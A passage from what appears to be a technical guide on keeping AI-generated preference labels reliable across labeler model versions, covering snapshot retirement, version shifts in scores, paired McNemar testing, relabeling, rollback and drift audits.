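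Labels can differ even when the model version is pinned. Anthropic keeps the weights fixed for each pinned name, but it can change the systems around the model, such as the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic. It acknowledges that these changes occasionally cause minor differences in behavior. The model name won't show such a change, but the date in the label record helps an investigator find it.

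Providers also retire snapshots. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and requests to a retired model fail. On September 30, 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. These dates apply only to platforms that Anthropic operates, and Amazon Bedrock sets its own. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized ones, while preview models may get as little as two weeks. These notice periods may not be reliable, because OpenAI gave only three months' notice that it would shut down its remaining GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini snapshots on January 14, 2027. GPT-4o mini was the judge in several of the rubric experiments described earlier, so researchers who want to repeat them exactly will soon need another way to run it.

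A model's retirement can also interrupt a project. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade essays in Portuguese and then in English. Between the two rounds, the provider restricted access to Claude Sonnet 4, so the study has no English scores from it.

When a provider announces that it will retire a model version, the developer should label the comparison set with that version one last time and test the replacement while both are still available. The saved labels remain useful after the shutdown, but they can't show how the old version would have labeled new responses. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, and it publishes shutdown dates in a form that code can check. A developer who uses an open-weight model can avoid losing access by keeping a copy of the weights, although the software that runs them can still change.

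### How much a new version changes the labels

Most recent measurements concern scores, which can change a lot between versions. Guo found that the share of papers rated acceptable was 52 percentage points lower with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 4.6 on 183 randomly chosen papers. Between two versions of Gemini, the share fell by 53 points on 60 papers. Rerunning the same version on the main sample of 24 papers changed whether a paper was rated acceptable in at most five cases. The two Opus versions still ranked papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on a set of 57 papers where their acceptance rates differed by 44 points.

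A change in harshness does less damage to pairwise labels. If a new version scores every response one point lower, the better response in each pair stays the same. The change matters when a developer uses a fixed pass mark or compares scores from different versions. Correlation with human scores won't reveal the change. Sunkavalli's 12 judges had similar correlations with human graders, between 0.47 and 0.56, yet their average scores differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale.

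Other changes do affect which response wins. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, but ranked the proposals in mostly the same order. Gemma 4 was harsher than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no fixed adjustment could convert one version's scores into the other's.

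The worst case was Mistral Small 3.2, which gave 93 percent of proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments about each proposal, and its lists of defects separated good proposals from bad ones at least as well as the previous version's. A labeler like this would be useless for live scoring with GRPO, because the policy learns nothing from equal scores. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the model didn't have this problem when it scored code reviews.

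Switching to the new Mistral version also changed 59 percent of the proposals ranked in the top 30 percent, but repeated runs of a single version changed the selection too. The switch itself added only about 14 percentage points for Mistral, compared with 35 for Gemma.

Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 test calls before adopting a new judge. If the scores have bunched together, the developer should not use the new judge. If the items' order has changed, the developer should rescore the old items or keep the old judge. If only the average has moved, an adjustment is enough. However, a small test can underestimate a shift. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the two models gave different pass-or-fail results on 12.5 percent of the test items but on 33 percent of a larger set. The direction of a shift is also hard to predict, since GPT-5.5 was stricter than its predecessor and Qwen 3.6 was more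 lenient.

For preference pairs, the best evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who measured how often judges matched existing labels. On a set of deliberately tricky pairs, accuracy rose from 46.3 percent with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 61.7 percent with the 4-billion-parameter one. Between successive releases of MiniMax M2, accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 points, and none of the nine differences was statistically significant. However, two versions can be equally accurate and still disagree on hundreds of pairs.

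### Testing a new version on the same pairs

Suppose the developer has a comparison set of 1,000 preference pairs, drawn at random from the batch with one pair per prompt. The old and new versions of the labeler both label the set and choose different responses in 90 pairs. People review only those 90, without knowing which version chose which response. They agree with the new version on 55 pairs and with the old one on 35.

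There are only two responses to choose from, so exactly one version matches the reviewer on each of the 90 pairs. On the other 910, the versions made the same choice, so either both match or neither does. Let m be the number of pairs where both match, b the number where only the new version does, and c the number where only the old one does. The gain in agreement is

(m + b)/1,000 − (m + c)/1,000 = (b − c)/1,000 = (55 − 35)/1,000 = 2 percentage points

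Because m cancels, nobody has to review the 910 pairs to calculate the gain.

McNemar's test shows whether a gain this large could easily be luck. If the versions were equally good, each of the 90 disagreements would be like a coin toss. The number won by the new version would average (b + c)/2 = 45, with a standard deviation of √(b + c)/2 = 4.74. The result is therefore

z = (b − c)/√(b + c) = 20/√90 = 2.11

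standard deviations from an even split. The normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.035, and an exact calculation with coin tosses gives about 0.045. Either way, equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven about 4 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval for the gain runs from about 0.1 to 3.9 points, so the new version is probably better, but perhaps only slightly.

Using the same pairs for both versions greatly reduces the number of human reviews needed. The paired test takes 90 reviews. If people instead reviewed a separate random sample for each version, and the versions had agreement rates of 78 and 80 percent, estimating the difference as precisely would take about 3,700 reviews per version. At a dollar per review, the paired test costs $90, so the developer can afford three reviewers per pair. This helps because reviewers' mistakes hide part of the gain.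 If a single reviewer is right 85 percent of the time, whichever version is right, a true lead of 20 pairs shrinks on average to 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 20 = 14.

The developer should also run the old version twice. Chen and colleagues compared two versions each of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which sometimes gave different answers to a repeated question. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites self-disagreement rates of 2.8 and 7.0 percent from that work. If the old labeler changes 70 of 1,000 labels on a rerun, most of the 90 differences may have little to do with the new version. The paired test remains valid, but 90 differences would be poor evidence that the new version follows different criteria.

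A test of this size can easily miss a small improvement. If the true gain is 2 points and the versions differ on 9 percent of pairs, the chance of a significant result is only slightly better than even. Raising that chance to 80 percent requires about 157 differing pairs, or a comparison set of roughly 1,750 pairs. The additional AI labels cost very little, and people would need to review only about 67 more pairs.

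The result doesn't measure the absolute quality of either version. Depending on how many of the 910 shared labels people agreed with, the new version's agreement rate could be anywhere from 5.5 to 96.5 percent and the old one's from 3.5 to 94.5 percent. The gain would be 2 points regardless. Measuring the agreement rate itself takes a random sample of the size calculated earlier, including pairs on which the versions agree.

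An overall gain can also hide a loss in one stratum. Suppose 12 of the 90 differing pairs were safety prompts, and people sided with the old version on 10 of them. The new version would have won the other pairs 53 to 25. A 10–2 split has an exact p-value of 0.039, which is weak evidence if the developer has checked six strata, but a good reason to keep the old version for safety prompts until people have reviewed more of them. If safety prompts were only 2 percent of the comparison set, about two of the 90 differing pairs would be safety pairs. That is too few to show a loss, since even a 5–0 split has a p-value of 0.06, so the set needs extra pairs from small, important strata. The developer must then weight the strata by their real size when calculating the overall gain.

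### Pooling, relabeling and rolling back

Labels from two versions can go into one training set if each label keeps its version number. Without the number, a difference between labelers can look like a difference between responses. In Sunkavalli's study, switching models partway through would have looked like a 133-point fall in students' essay scores. Rescoring a fixed set of essays with both models and adjusting for the difference reduced the apparent fall to 0.1 points. In RLAIF, a later policy can similarly seem worse than an early one if a harsher version of the labeler scores it.

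With pairwise labels, each version has its own biases. In the earlier example, the labeler chose the longer response 7 points more often than people did. If a new version doesn't share this bias, applying the same correction to its labels would introduce a bias toward short responses. Similarly, an agreement rate for the mixed file would describe neither version.

Relabeling the old data makes sense if the developer will train on it again and the new version has passed both the paired test and its own audit. At the rates in the example, relabeling the batch of 200,000 would change about 18,000 labels, improving 11,000 and making 7,000 worse. The net gain of 4,000 would cost less than $2,000. If the new version does worse on one stratum, the developer can keep the old labels for that stratum. The case for relabeling is stronger for scores than for pairwise choices, because old and new scores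 aren't comparable if the new version is harsher or more lenient.

The developer should store new labels alongside the old ones, not overwrite them, so that the change can be undone. To roll back, the developer resumes labeling with the old version, uses the version field to find every label the faulty version produced, and restores the earlier labels. Any reward model trained on the faulty labels needs retraining. The policy must go back to a checkpoint from before it learned from that reward model or, if the labeler scored responses live, from before the switch to the faulty version. The developer should therefore record which labeler version each reward model and policy checkpoint depended on.

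The developer can roll back to the old snapshot only while it still runs. If the provider shuts it down in 60 days, the developer has 60 days to find serious faults in its replacement. If one turns up later, the developer can either use another model that has passed the same tests or pause labeling and rely on the saved labels.

### When to audit again

| Event | Comparison set | Fresh random sample |
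|---|---|---|
| New model snapshot, including a replacement for a retired one | Run the paired test | Review one |
| New system prompt, rubric, examples or sampling settings | Run the paired test | Review one |
| New parsing code | Reparse the saved outputs and review the labels that change | Review one if many labels change |
| New response-order scheme | Relabel and run the paired test | Review one if many labels change |
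| New serving setup, or an unexplained shift in the labels | Relabel and compare with the saved labels | Review one if the shift is larger than in ordinary reruns |
| New policy responses, with the labeler unchanged | Can't detect the change | Review one |
| New topics, languages or types of prompt | Can't detect the change, so add such pairs for future tests | Review one |
| New guidelines for human reviewers | Have people review the disputed pairs again | Review one under the new guidelines |

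A change in the policy is the easiest of these events to overlook because the labeler stays the same. A fixed labeler can become less reliable as training changes the policy's responses, as happened in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues. Developers should audit fresh responses at intervals during training, and whenever the responses' length, format or refusal rate changes noticeably.

If agreement with human reviewers on fresh samples falls from 78 to 72 percent, the labeler may have changed or the new responses may be harder to judge, and the fresh samples alone can't show which. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates these causes by having the judge repeatedly score a fixed set of human-labeled items. Since the items and their human labels never change, a lasting shift in the judge's scores must come from the judge. If those scores hold steady while agreement on fresh samples falls,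 the developer should look at the responses, the prompts and the human reviewers.

In Li's tests, when one Gemini model replaced another as the judge, the method detected a change in the judge in all 60 runs. When a stricter prompt made the product appear to get worse, the method correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. Li also tried a common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score. This raised a false alarm in 75 percent of runs where nothing had changed, for the same reason that checking an audit repeatedly makes its intervals unreliable.

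A developer can more simply relabel the comparison set every week and count the labels that differ from the saved ones. This requires no human labels and costs less than $10 for 1,000 pairs. If 30 labels usually differ and one week 90 do, something in the labeler has almost certainly changed, even if its recorded version hasn't. A small set can catch large shifts in scores. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were enough to detect four of five version changes, though detecting the smallest change took about 100.

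The comparison set should stay fixed and separate from the pairs used to write prompts or train models. Over several version changes it will accumulate human labels, but only for pairs on which two versions disagreed. These pairs are probably harder than average, so they can't replace a random sample for estimating the agreement rate. When the policy has changed so much that the set's responses no longer resemble current ones, the developer can draw a new set and have the current labeler label both before retiring the old one.
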